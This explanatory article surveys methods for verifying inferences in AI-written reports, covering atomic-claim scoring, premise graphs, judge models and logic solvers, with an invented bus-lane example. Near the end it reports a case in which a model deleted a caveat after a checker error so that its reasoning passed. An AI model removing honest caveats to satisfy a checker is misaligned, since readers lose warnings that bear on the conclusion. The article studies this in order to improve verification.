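# Verifying inferences and conclusions that depend on several individually checked claims

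## How can every claim be true and the conclusion still be unsupported?

Inference verification checks whether a text's conclusions follow from the facts it gives, and whether those facts can all be true at once. Most automatic checkers of AI-written text check only the facts themselves. This gap matters most for deep research reports, the long reports that an AI system writes after searching and combining many sources, because people read them largely for their conclusions. A conclusion can be unsupported even when each statement it rests on passes a check.

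### How claim-by-claim checking works

The usual procedure starts with a language model that splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that a checker can test one at a time. The model also rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, putting "the bus lane" where the text had "it". A search then fetches evidence for each claim from Wikipedia, the web or the documents that the text cites. Next a judge model, which is a language model in the role of grader, reads one claim beside its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it. The score of the whole text is the share of claims that pass:

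score = S / T

Here S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so a text with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 90%. For a claim to count as supported, *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) requires at least one passage in the source to support it beyond debate. Since a writer could reach 100% with a single safe statement, some versions also reward the number of supported claims, up to a fixed limit.

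The procedure took this form in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which split machine-written biographies into atomic facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. Human graders scored the ChatGPT of that time at 58.3% and PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine, at 71.5%.

The method is still standard. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) lists FActScore and two successors, SAFE and VeriScore, as metrics that benchmarks use, and *EAVer* (2026) describes all three as verifying claims independently. Amatya and colleagues also found that these metrics credit a supported claim whether or not it is relevant to the question. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, scores fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method whose models answered at length. Changing the judge model or the source of evidence changed the results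 more than any of the five training methods they compared.

Biographies suited the procedure well because a biography is mostly a list of facts, few of which depend on the others. Arguments are harder, because splitting one into separate claims can remove the connections between them, which are what needs checking. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking, found no stated criterion for when the truth of all the atoms a claim is split into guarantees the truth of the whole claim.

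### Premises, inference steps and warrants

In the argument "The museum is closed every Monday; today is Monday; so the museum is closed today," the first two statements are premises, claims that another claim is meant to follow from. "The museum is closed today" is a derived claim, because the speaker reached it by reasoning rather than taking it from a source. The move from the premises to the derived claim is an inference step. Here the premises entail the derived claim, which means that if they are both true, it cannot be false.

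An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the same definitions. If the museum does open on Mondays in August, a premise is false, so the argument is no longer sound. It is still valid because its premises still entail its conclusion.

An invalid argument can be hard to spot when its premises and conclusion are all true. For example, someone might argue that the museum is closed every Monday and is closed today, so today is Monday. A reader who checks each claim separately on a Monday could find all three true. The argument is still invalid, because the premises don't rule out the museum also closing on another day, such as a Thursday holiday.

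Most reasoning outside mathematics does not aim at strict entailment. For example, someone sees a wet pavement and concludes that it rained overnight. That step depends on a warrant, a rule or assumption, often unstated, that connects evidence to a conclusion. Here the warrant is that rain is what usually wets this pavement, and the inference would fail if a street-cleaning lorry had wet it instead. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, and *Toulmin's Structure of Arguments*, an online summary of his scheme, defines a warrant as the justification that a claim follows from its grounds. (Kekatos and colleagues use the word differently, for any separately checkable record of what a checking system has guaranteed.) Automated systems often loosen entailment too, by treating it as a matter of degree. In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, a passage entails a claim with probability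 0.8.

### An invented report on a bus lane

In this invented example, with invented figures, a city opens a bus lane and an AI system writes a report about it. The report says that yearly trips rose from 4.0 million to 4.4 million after the lane opened, that the city cut fares in the same month, and that the lane therefore caused the rise. In three other places, it says that the whole project cost 10 million dollars, that building the lane took 6 million of this, and that the project's signals, a separate item, took 5 million. It also gives a cost of 25 dollars per added yearly trip, which no source states.

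Suppose the trip counts come from the bus operator, the fare cut from council minutes, and the three costs from three city papers. The city's press office has also issued a statement crediting the lane with the rise. A claim-by-claim check might go as follows.

| Atomic claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly trips were 4.0 million before the lane opened | Operator's count | Supported |
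| Yearly trips were 4.4 million after the lane opened | Operator's count | Supported |
| The city cut fares in the month the lane opened | Council minutes | Supported |
| The lane caused the rise in trips | Press statement | Supported |
| The project cost 10 million dollars in all | City paper | Supported |
| Building the lane took 6 million dollars of the project's cost | City paper | Supported |
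| Signals, a separate item in the project, took 5 million dollars | City paper | Supported |
| The project cost 25 dollars per added yearly trip | Nothing | Not supported |

Seven of the eight claims pass, for a score of 87.5%. The one that fails is arithmetic that follows exactly from figures in the report. If the writer deletes it, the score rises to 100%, but the report still contains a bad causal argument and an impossible set of costs.

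### The conclusion that does not follow

The lane opened and trips rose, but fares fell in the same month, and the lower fares could have brought in all 400,000 extra trips by themselves. The premises can therefore all be true while the conclusion is false, so they do not entail it. The argument lacks a causal premise, such as that trips would not have risen this much without the lane. The report mentions the fare cut, the fact that most weakens its conclusion, but its argument does not account for it.

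The result of a claim-by-claim check depends on how the splitter treats the word "therefore". It may drop the word and keep only the facts on either side of it. Or it may keep "the lane caused the rise in trips" as an atomic claim, as in the table, to be checked against sources. The press statement then counts as support, although the press office's reasoning may be no better than the report's. Without the press statement, the claim would fail, but the check would treat it like a wrong date. Min and colleagues give every atomic fact equal weight, so under their formula the conclusion of the bus report counts for one eighth of the score, the same as the month of the fare cut. If twelve true statements about the city's bus fleet were added to the table as it stands, the conclusion's share would fall to one twentieth and the report would score 19 out of 20, or 95%.

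In *LOREFACT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how existing checkers handle such links. They give the example of a sentence saying that Mars rotates more slowly than Earth because it has less mass. Splitting it yields two true claims, that Mars has less mass and that Mars rotates more slowly, but leaves out the false "because". For the main experiment, they had the language model GPT-4o write 1,080 long answers around deliberately faulty statements, then ran three checkers on them. The average scores were 93.0% from SAFE, 93.3% from VeriScore and 89.2% from Factcheck-GPT. Ignoring the links cannot fully explain these high scores, since some of the faulty statements contained a false fact, either alongside a bad link or instead of one.

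In a smaller test, Xie and colleagues used 50 real statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each chosen because it involved a logical relation. Factcheck-GPT missed the relation in 48% of them, SAFE in 60% and VeriScore in 78%. Because of how the statements were chosen, the test doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary text, but it suggests that these checkers miss such relations about half the time or more.

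The text can leave the link unstated. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses a sentence saying that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her. Readers assume that the fight came first, and usually that it was part of the reason. If John had made the decision before the fight, both halves of the sentence would be true, but readers would still form a false belief. The bus report could similarly state only that the lane opened and trips rose by 10%, leaving readers to infer that the lane caused the rise.

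Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) test this weakness in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In their benchmark, MontageLie, a language model retells the events of a true story in a shuffled order that suggests false causes. Every existing evaluator they tried averaged below 65% AUC-ROC at telling the false stories from the true ones. AUC-ROC is the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen true text above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gets 50%. FActScore averaged 50.45%. The models used are well behind current ones, but a stronger judge would be of limited help to a method like FActScore, because a judge that reads one claim at a time isn't shown the order of events.

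### Costs that fit in pairs but not together

The bus report makes three cost claims, pages apart: the whole project cost 10 million dollars, the lane cost 6 million, and the signals cost 5 million. Any two of these claims are consistent. A 10 million dollar project could include either the lane or the signals at the stated cost, and it could include both if the total were at least 11 million. But the three claims can't all be true, and a reader has to compare all three to see this.

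Checking each claim against its source cannot reveal this, because each claim does have a source. Min and colleagues state that their score assumes the pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict, which they judged reasonable for biographies and Wikipedia. The assumption is less safe for city papers. The 10 million might be an early budget and the other two figures final accounts, or the 5 million might include signals on a neighbouring street. In either case, at least one of the three claims must be false as the report words it, even though a source supports it.

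Comparing the claims two at a time does not reveal the conflict either, because all three pairs are consistent. The three claims form a minimal conflicting set, which means that removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that sets that are consistent in every pair but inconsistent as a whole can be arbitrarily large. An argument that uses all three costs as premises can never be sound, however careful its steps, because its premises cannot all be true.

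### A figure that no document contains

The 25 dollars come from a subtraction and a division:

10,000,000 dollars / (4,400,000 − 4,000,000 trips) = 25 dollars per added yearly trip

This claim is derived from three premises, the total cost and the two trip counts. The premises entail the claim, but the checker in the table rejects it because of the way the checker handles evidence. Many checkers use the claim's wording as the search query, and no web page mentions 25 dollars per added trip. Even if a search found the right documents, the cost would be in a city paper and the counts in the operator's statistics. The rule that Marinescu and colleagues set out requires a single passage to support the claim, and neither document does so alone.

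Instructions to judge models differ on this point. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), an evaluation of how deep research systems revise their reports, tells its judge to answer "insufficient" when the reference lacks key evidence. That would be the right answer for a judge that sees only the city paper or only the trip counts. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing deep research reports, has its judge mark a source as "partial" if it supports only one component of a claim. But its instructions also allow joint evidence to support a claim, while forbidding the judge to infer missing premises. Under those instructions, the two documents could jointly support the figure if the judge receives them together and does the division.

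The 25 dollar figure still isn't safe to repeat. Any mistake in the total carries over to it. If the project really cost 11 million dollars, as the two separate items suggest, the answer is 27.50 dollars, and the 25 is a propagated error, a claim that follows correctly from earlier claims but is unsupported because one of them is wrong. The word "added" is also ambiguous. If it means only that there were more trips than before, the arithmetic is enough. But a reader deciding whether to build another lane will probably take it to mean trips that the lane brought in, and that reading depends on the causal conclusion, which the report didn't support. If the lane accounted for half of the extra trips and the fare cut for the other half, each trip that the lane brought in cost 50 dollars.

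## How does a checker find what a step rests on and test whether it follows?

The 25 dollar figure failed the claim-by-claim check because the checker searched for a document that stated it and ignored the claims it came from. A step-by-step checker uses those claims. It first separates steps that state outside facts from steps that infer something. For each inference, it finds the premises and gives a judge model only those premises and the derived claim to determine whether the claim follows. It then marks every later claim that depends, directly or indirectly, on a wrong one.

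Researchers developed this procedure mostly on chains of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out to reach an answer. In papers on the subject, a "step" is any sentence or short passage of that reasoning, including one that only states a fact.

### Separating outside facts from inferences

A step in an answer can state a fact that needs a source (an attribution step), infer something from earlier steps (a logical step), or do both. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction in REVEAL, a benchmark of 1,002 answers that three language models wrote to 704 questions. Human annotators labelled each step in those answers as one kind or both.

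The annotators checked source support and logic in separate tasks. For an attribution step, they read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and decided whether any of them supported it. For a logical step, they assumed all outside facts were true and judged only whether the step followed. One example answer puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so the logical step counts as correct.

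In REVEAL's main test set, 77.3% of answers had at least one step that the paragraphs did not fully support. That overstates how often the models were wrong, because 21 of the 40 unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined were true. Faulty inferences were rarer, appearing in 18.5% of answers, but the language models of the time were poor at catching them. They tended to judge logical steps correct, and their F1 on the faulty ones was only about 33% to 47%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, with recall, the share of wrong steps that are flagged, and is high only when both are.

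Judging the steps one by one still worked better than judging the whole answer at once. With PaLM 2, the best of the four models in this comparison, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers was 76.4% when a program combined the step verdicts and 61.9% when the model gave a single verdict.

### Showing the judge only what a step needs

An inference late in a long text may need only two of the forty claims before it. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, suspected that the other claims distract the judge. They had ChatGPT write its reasoning in a format called Natural Program, which numbers every fact in the question and every reasoning step. Each step must cite the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it uses, so a judge can check it by reading only that step and its cited premises.

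The test used six kinds of problem, with 50 valid and 50 faulty chains of each kind. When ChatGPT judged each ordinary chain as a whole, it accepted 97% of the valid ones but caught only 7% of the faulty ones, an average of 52%, which is about what random guessing would get. With Natural Program, it accepted 85% of the valid chains and caught 54% of the faulty ones, an average of 69%.

Those two conditions differ in several ways, so a second comparison is more informative about distraction. The judge checked one step at a time in both conditions, and averaged 57% when it was given everything before the step and 69% when it was given only the cited premises. The prompt mattered at least as much. With only the cited premises but no worked example of a check, the average fell to 53%. On one task, joining the last letters of a list of words, the method stayed at 51%. Each step in that task depends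 on all the earlier ones, so nothing can be left out.

Natural Program also relies on the writer to cite premises correctly. In one solution, ChatGPT correctly calculated April's rainfall by subtracting 0.35 inches from March's 0.81, but cited only the premise containing the 0.35. The check rejected the step because of the missing citation. A bigger limitation when checking reports is that most texts don't number their premises.

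### Finding the premises of a finished text

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) have a language model find each step's premises after the reasoning is written, so the reasoning needs no special format. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it and contains nothing unnecessary. Drawing an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it gives a dependency graph.

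They compared two ways of asking for the premises. The model can read the chain up to a given step and list all of that step's premises at once. Or it can consider each earlier step in turn and answer whether that one is a premise. For a chain of n steps, the number of model calls is about:

all at once: n

one pair at a time: n(n − 1) / 2

For 100 steps, that is 100 calls against 4,950.

Asking a model to identify all of a step's premises at once took fewer queries than asking about each pair of steps, and it was also more accurate. On correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4o's F1 at finding premises was 91.5% when asked for them all at once and 85.6% when asked pair by pair. The gap was wider on solutions with planted errors, at 88.7% against 72.8%. Pairwise questions led the models to accept too many premises, including steps that supported the claim only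 through another step.

A missing premise can make a good step impossible to verify, so Mukherjee and colleagues cared most about recall, the share of a step's true premises that the model finds. With the all-at-once question, recall across four sets of maths problems was 90% to 94% for GPT-4o, 96% to 98% for the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and only 60% to 73% for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Tracing one error through five steps

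Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish errors that a step makes itself from propagated errors, which it inherits from its premises and which they call accumulation errors. To find a step's own errors, a judge model checks the step alone for miscalculations and checks it against its premises for claims that don't fit them. A program can find accumulation errors without a judge model by following the arrows that link steps to their premises.

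The bus report can serve as an example if we assume its writer made a subtraction error. The table takes the 10 million dollars as correct because the disagreement over the project's total cost doesn't matter here.

| Step | Claim | Premises | Check of the step itself | Result after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly trips were 4.0 million before the lane opened and 4.4 million after | None (outside fact) | Source supports it | Correct |
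| 2 | Yearly trips rose by 500,000 | 1 | Does not follow | Error |
| 3 | The project cost 10 million dollars | None (outside fact) | Source supports it | Correct |
| 4 | Yearly trips rose by 10% | 1 | Follows | Correct |
| 5 | The project cost 20 dollars per added yearly trip | 2, 3 | Follows | Propagated error |

The true rise is 400,000, so step 2 is wrong. Step 5 correctly divides 10 million by 500,000 to get 20, so a judge that sees only steps 2 and 3 should accept it. The program then finds that step 5 rests on a wrong premise and marks step 5 as a propagated error. Once the writer corrects step 2, step 5 divides 10 million by 400,000 and gets 25 dollars.

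Steps 3 and 4 also come after the mistake, but neither rests on it, so both are still correct. Earlier work often discarded everything after the first error, which would remove these two correct steps. Finding the premises in this chain takes four calls with the all-at-once question, since step 1 has nothing before it, or ten calls with a separate question for each pair of steps.

Benchmarks differ in how they label a step like step 5. REVEAL leaves its logical correctness undefined. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of science and logic problems, doesn't need a label for it because the task is only to find the earliest wrong step, which here is step 2. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, and normally gives it the same error type as the original. A step that only restates the error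 can still count as correct. The same set of verdicts could therefore earn different scores on different benchmarks.

### How much premise lists helped

To test the whole method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL from 607 solutions to maths problems, most of them written by Llama 3.1 8B. The solutions include 203 that reached the right answer, 214 that reached a wrong one, and 190 correct solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted an error, with the later steps adjusted to match. OpenAI's o1-preview model supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5. Of the 1,505 wrong steps in PERL, 741 (49%) were propagated errors.

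In the baseline, the judge model labelled the current step given the question and everything written so far. In the new method, the same model first listed the step's premises and then judged the step against them. The table gives the share of steps that each version labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Judge model and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Propagated errors |
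|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, everything so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, everything so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

With premise lists, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69% to 80% over all the GSM8K solutions and from 67% to 76% on the harder MATH problems. But false alarms also became more common. On MATH solutions with right answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%. The smallest Llama model did worse overall on MATH when it had the lists.

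I would be cautious about crediting all of this to less distraction.

The new method also has the judge check arithmetic and logic separately, and it uses a program to mark errors carried over from earlier steps. The program probably accounts for much of the largest gain, because if step 5 depends on step 2 and the judge has marked step 2 as wrong, marking step 5 takes no judgement. But if the judge misses the error in step 2, the program won't mark step 5 either.

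Better premise lists would not have helped much. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.9% with the premises it found itself and 81.5% with the reference premises, so most of its remaining mistakes came from judging the steps. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. With premise lists, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but 65% in solutions where the model that wrote them made the errors itself. Benchmarks that rely on planted errors may therefore overstate how well checkers work.

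### When the dependency graph is wrong

If the graph of the bus example leaves out the arrow from step 2 to step 5, the judge is given only the project's cost and should reject the division, even though it is correct. If the judge accepts the step anyway, the tracing fails because no arrow connects step 5 to the error.

Some premises are unstated, so a graph built only from the text's steps omits them. Ling and colleagues let the judge fill in common knowledge, such as the number of days in November. That is reasonable for calendar facts, but the same freedom lets a judge supply a doubtful premise, such as that only a bus lane could have raised the number of trips.

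Mukherjee and colleagues argue that an extra premise doesn't stop a judge from verifying a step, but a false link can cause an error to be traced to a claim that doesn't depend on it. For example, an arrow from step 2 to step 4 would cause a correct claim to be labeled a propagated error. This could happen fairly often, since GPT-4o's precision at listing premises was 86% on GSM8K but only 69% to 75% on the other three sets. Some extra links are harmless because they come from indirect premises, whose errors the claim would inherit anyway.

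Plain arrows also can't express two independent routes to one claim. The bus report might support the rise in trips with the operator's counts and, separately, with ticket sales. If the counts are wrong, the ticket sales still support the claim, but a rule that marks any step with a wrong premise would reject it. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, proposes storing each inference as a record of the premises that it needs together, with a separate record for each alternative:

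(count before AND count after) OR ticket sales → trips rose

Park's scheme analyses one chosen route at a time. A checker with records of such routes could keep a claim as long as one complete route to it contains no error. Park's paper is a design for future work and reports no tests on real proofs.

A graph can also contain a circle, in which a claim ends up supporting itself. The argument itself may be circular, or the graph may be wrong because an assumption was confused with a conclusion or two versions of a proof were mixed. Park's rule is to report the circle and investigate it, since deleting an arrow to remove it could hide either problem.

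### What a program can check

A program can find a circle in an argument graph with certainty, but it cannot tell whether an arrow belongs there. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) sort the properties of such a graph by how they can be checked. A program can check whether every premise reference points to an existing claim, whether two claims share a label, and whether each claim's wording occurs in the source text. A solver can determine what follows from the formal rules in which the graph is written. A language model or a person has to judge whether the arrows match what the text means.

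In their experiment, a program checked the structure of arguments faster and more reliably than a language model. They took 112 short texts with argument graphs drawn by people and planted one structural defect at a time, making 404 faulty graphs. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed each graph three times. For every type of defect, including circles, it caught at least 96% of cases in at least one of the three runs. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its verdict changed between identical runs on 6.2% of the correct graphs. The program caught every defect and raised no false alarms, which was guaranteed because its rules define the defects. It took about a millisecond, while the model took almost three seconds.

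Bąba and Chudziak think the model found circles so easily because the graphs had only three to ten points each. The model raised false objections more often in graphs with exceptions (13.8%) than in other graphs (5.6%). In some of these cases, it treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. The fare cut in the bus report is a blocking premise.

Exact checks cover only what somebody has defined. When the same model filled in the type of each argument without a list of permitted types, it entered invalid ones in 24 of the 112 graphs, and neither the program nor the reviewing model had a rule for catching them. Park makes a similar point about tracing. If U is the set of claims marked as unresolved, a program can calculate for any claim v:

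I(v) = 1 if v or anything it rests on is in U, and 0 otherwise

A result of 0 means only that nobody has recorded a problem, so it cannot establish that v is right.

Testing whether a step follows remains the hard part. Most of the methods here use a judge model for this, though VeriCoT uses a logic solver, and ARES and coherent factuality use probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

### Locating wrong steps in 2026

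Judge models have improved a great deal since Ling and colleagues' experiments. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested recent ones on Hard2Verify, 200 solutions to competition maths problems in which people had labelled each step. Their main measure is balanced F1, where R is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags and S is the share of correct steps that it leaves alone:

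balanced F1 = 2RS / (R + S)

GPT-5.4 scored 83.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7%. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed 37.5% of the incorrect steps.

These judges read the whole solution at once, without premise lists. Wang and colleagues improved on a single reading by combining several. Three runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b, followed by a discussion between them, reached 82.3%, 13 points above the best single run. Much of the gain from such panels came from pooling the findings of separate readings. Requiring a majority to flag exactly the same step gave recall of only 38% to 63%, because the readings seldom agreed on the location.

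The test set in *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is closer to ordinary prose. It has 437 chains of reasoning about written passages, with human labels on 2,044 steps. Half of the sources are questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages, and half are logic questions from exams. Gemini 3.1 Pro found unfaithful steps with an F1 of 81.5%, and GPT-5.4 with an F1 of 78.5%. Pham and colleagues chose chains on which three weaker judge models had disagreed, so typical cases may be easier. The final answer was still right in 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, which makes it a poor test of the reasoning.

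GRACE also gives mixed evidence on checking one step at a time. Gemma 4 31B scored 77.5% when it labelled all the steps together and 67.3% when it labelled them one at a time, while Qwen3.5 27B scored 74.6% and 75.6%. The judge was given all the earlier steps in both versions, so the comparison doesn't test whether it helps to show only the premises a step rests on. Adding a list of error types raised Gemma's score by about 9 points and Qwen's by about 6.

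*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) does reuse the all-at-once premise search, combining it with web searches and a logic solver. On 13 long chains with 1,171 checkable sentences, this system found 80% of the wrong sentences, while GPT-5 with a plain prompt found 66%. But only 31% of the system's flags were right, compared with 43% of GPT-5's, and its F1 was lower, at 38.6% against 47.0%. The system deliberately flags steps with missing evidence or unstated assumptions, so the premise search may not be the cause of the lower scores. Still, none of these 2026 results shows that hiding irrelevant claims makes the strongest judges more accurate, as it did for ChatGPT in 2023.

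Other work focuses on the first wrong step, since that is the one to repair. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) gives credit on a faulty chain only for naming the exact step where the error began, not a later step that shows its effects. A model's own confidence helps little in finding that step. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026), three models' estimates of how likely a step was to be true separated first errors from correct steps with an AUC-ROC of 51% to 52%, barely better than guessing.

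### How far the results carry over to prose

Tracing carries over from mathematics unchanged, because following arrows doesn't depend on what the claims are about. It is less certain that finding the arrows carries over. The chains that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed average about seven steps, and most premises in a maths solution are explicit. CompareDR builds graphs of whole reports, where a claim's premises can be pages away or missing, so 90% recall on word problems is weak evidence of how well a checker can find the arrows in a report.

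Judge models' scores don't settle the question either. Opus 4.6 scored 73.7% on Hard2Verify and 58.4% on DeltaBench, which mixes science, coding and general reasoning, but the two benchmarks differ in more than subject, and DeltaBench isn't ordinary prose. People also find it harder to say what follows in prose. In REVEAL, annotators' agreement on logical steps was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the answers as too disputed to score. Agreement in GRACE was much higher, at 0.82 on a similar scale, but its annotators had specific error types to look for and passages that contained everything they needed.

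The most serious difference is that claims outside the premises can weaken most conclusions in a report. In a mathematical proof, a step that follows from its premises still follows whatever else is true, so hiding the other claims from the judge is safe. The fare cut weakens the bus report's causal claim but is not one of its premises, so a judge given only the premises can't take it into account. A checker for prose would have to search for claims that weaken a step as well as those that support it, which neither Natural Program nor Mukherjee and colleagues' method does.

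Benchmarks are little help in judging how well a checker would do this. When Pham and colleagues built GRACE, they kept only exam questions that could be answered from the passage alone, which removed 65% of the questions from one exam dataset and 52% from the other. The questions they wanted to exclude include those that ask which new fact would weaken an argument.

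## Can a logic solver check an argument written in ordinary language?

A logic solver is a program that checks whether one formula follows from others. Barring bugs, its verdicts are certain, unlike a judge model's. But a solver works only on formulas, so a language model first has to translate the argument and usually add premises that the writer left unstated. The solver doesn't check whether the translation is faithful or the premises are true, and most errors come from those two sources.

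### What a solver works out

A solver tests a conclusion by looking for a counterexample. It adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises and searches for a situation in which they are all true. In the museum argument, no such situation exists, because the museum cannot close every Monday and be open today if today is Monday. The premises therefore entail the conclusion. The solver can then search again, with the conclusion in place of its denial, to check whether the premises rule the conclusion out.

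| Can the premises be true and the conclusion false? | Can the premises be true and the conclusion true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Entailed |
| Yes | No | Contradicted |
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| No | No | The premises contradict each other |

The bottom row matters because premises that contradict each other entail every conclusion. No situation makes them all true, so none can serve as a counterexample. The bus report's three costs contradict each other once someone adds the premise that a project costs at least as much as its separate parts. From those four premises, a solver could derive both that the lane caused the rise in trips and that it didn't. A checker that ran only the first search would accept both conclusions.

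### The bus-lane argument as formulas

The report's causal argument has two premises and a conclusion:

Opened(lane)
RoseAfter(trips, lane)
therefore Caused(lane, trips)

The verdict is "neither". To the solver, "Caused" is only a label, and nothing in the premises connects it to "RoseAfter". This extra premise would connect them:

for every change x: if RoseAfter(trips, x), then Caused(x, trips)

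In words, the new premise is that a change causes any rise in trips that follows it. The argument is now valid and the solver accepts it, but it is unsound because this premise is false. Trips also rose after the fare cut, so the premise entails that the fare cut caused the rise. It would entail the same about repainting the bus shelters if the city had done that in the same month.

Adding the fare cut as a premise doesn't help, because in standard logic an extra premise never cancels an entailment. The fare cut should only make a reader less confident in the conclusion, and a solver doesn't output degrees of confidence.

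### How VeriCoT checks a chain of thought

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) combines a solver with a language model to check reasoning about ordinary text. It takes a question, any accompanying document, and the chain of thought that a model wrote in answer. It works through the chain one step at a time and keeps a list of the formulas accepted so far.

In their worked example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. Under the document's rules, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

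The language model first translates a step into a formula. It reuses names from earlier steps so that "Charlie" and "birth year" keep one meaning throughout. It can add new names if the old ones can't express the step. If several attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.

The solver then compares the formula with the list. The step passes if the list entails it and fails if the list contradicts it. If the list does neither, the language model proposes missing premises from the question, the document or common sense. The solver discards any that conflict with the list and tests whether the rest complete the inference. If they don't, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded.

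| Step | First verdict | Premise that the model added | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | Neither | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | Neither | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | Neither | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
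| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | Entailed | None | |

The steps so far don't prevent the language model from adding a false premise that is consistent with the list. A judge model can therefore check whether the document supports each premise attributed to it, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable in context. This review is optional in the basic procedure.

The second step shows how much depends on the exact wording of a premise. If the step had made Charlie at most 15, the solver should have returned "neither", because the premise about ages only limits his age to 18 or less, and a boy of 12 satisfies both limits. The step would then fail only if the model found no premise to support it. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have found a contradiction with the premise, but this doesn't follow from their formulas. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as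 that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

### How much a pass told about the answer

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 questions from ProofWriter (artificial puzzles made of short facts and rules), 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 367 tax law questions from SARA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did the translating. The last column of this table is calculated from their other figures by subtraction.

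| Test set | Chains that passed | Right answers among passes | Right answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass was informative on the puzzles, whose sentences are already close to formulas, but meant very little on the biomedical questions. Only about 86 biomedical chains passed, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. None of these figures measures how often a translation went wrong, because a faulty chain can still reach the right answer.

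Ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated. When Feng and colleagues turned off the generation of missing premises, only 3.3% of the ProofWriter chains, 2.9% of the BioASQ chains and 0.6% of the SARA chains passed. Nearly every pass depended on premises that a language model had added. The judge model accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the test set. The rate was lowest for tax law, where the judge did not accept about one in six, and a chain can need several such premises.

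### Failures and what happened to them

In the best published example, the solver found a contradiction. A chain of thought included the claim that connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, could deliver large drug molecules. An earlier step had stated that the pores admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and the language model had supplied the premise that large polymer drugs are heavier than that. Checking each claim separately could have passed both the size limit and the claim about drug delivery.

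Another example shows that a solver can check a claim only against the premises it is given. In a ProofWriter puzzle, a chain of reasoning correctly used the fact that the mouse eats the tiger, but added that no other animal eats anything. The addition was false, because a rabbit in the puzzle eats a dog. VeriCoT marked it as ungrounded rather than contradicted, because the language model had not collected the fact about the rabbit as a premise.

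The third example is more worrying for checking reports. A chain about tax on farm wages included a caveat that there might be "jurisdictional implications" on which the statute excerpt gave no information. VeriCoT's formulas can't express "might", so the step containing it failed as untranslatable. After receiving the error, the model deleted the step, and the revised chain passed. The caveat may have been unnecessary for that question. In research reports, however, writers often use caveats to admit what could undermine the conclusion, and a checker that encourages deleting them would make the report worse.

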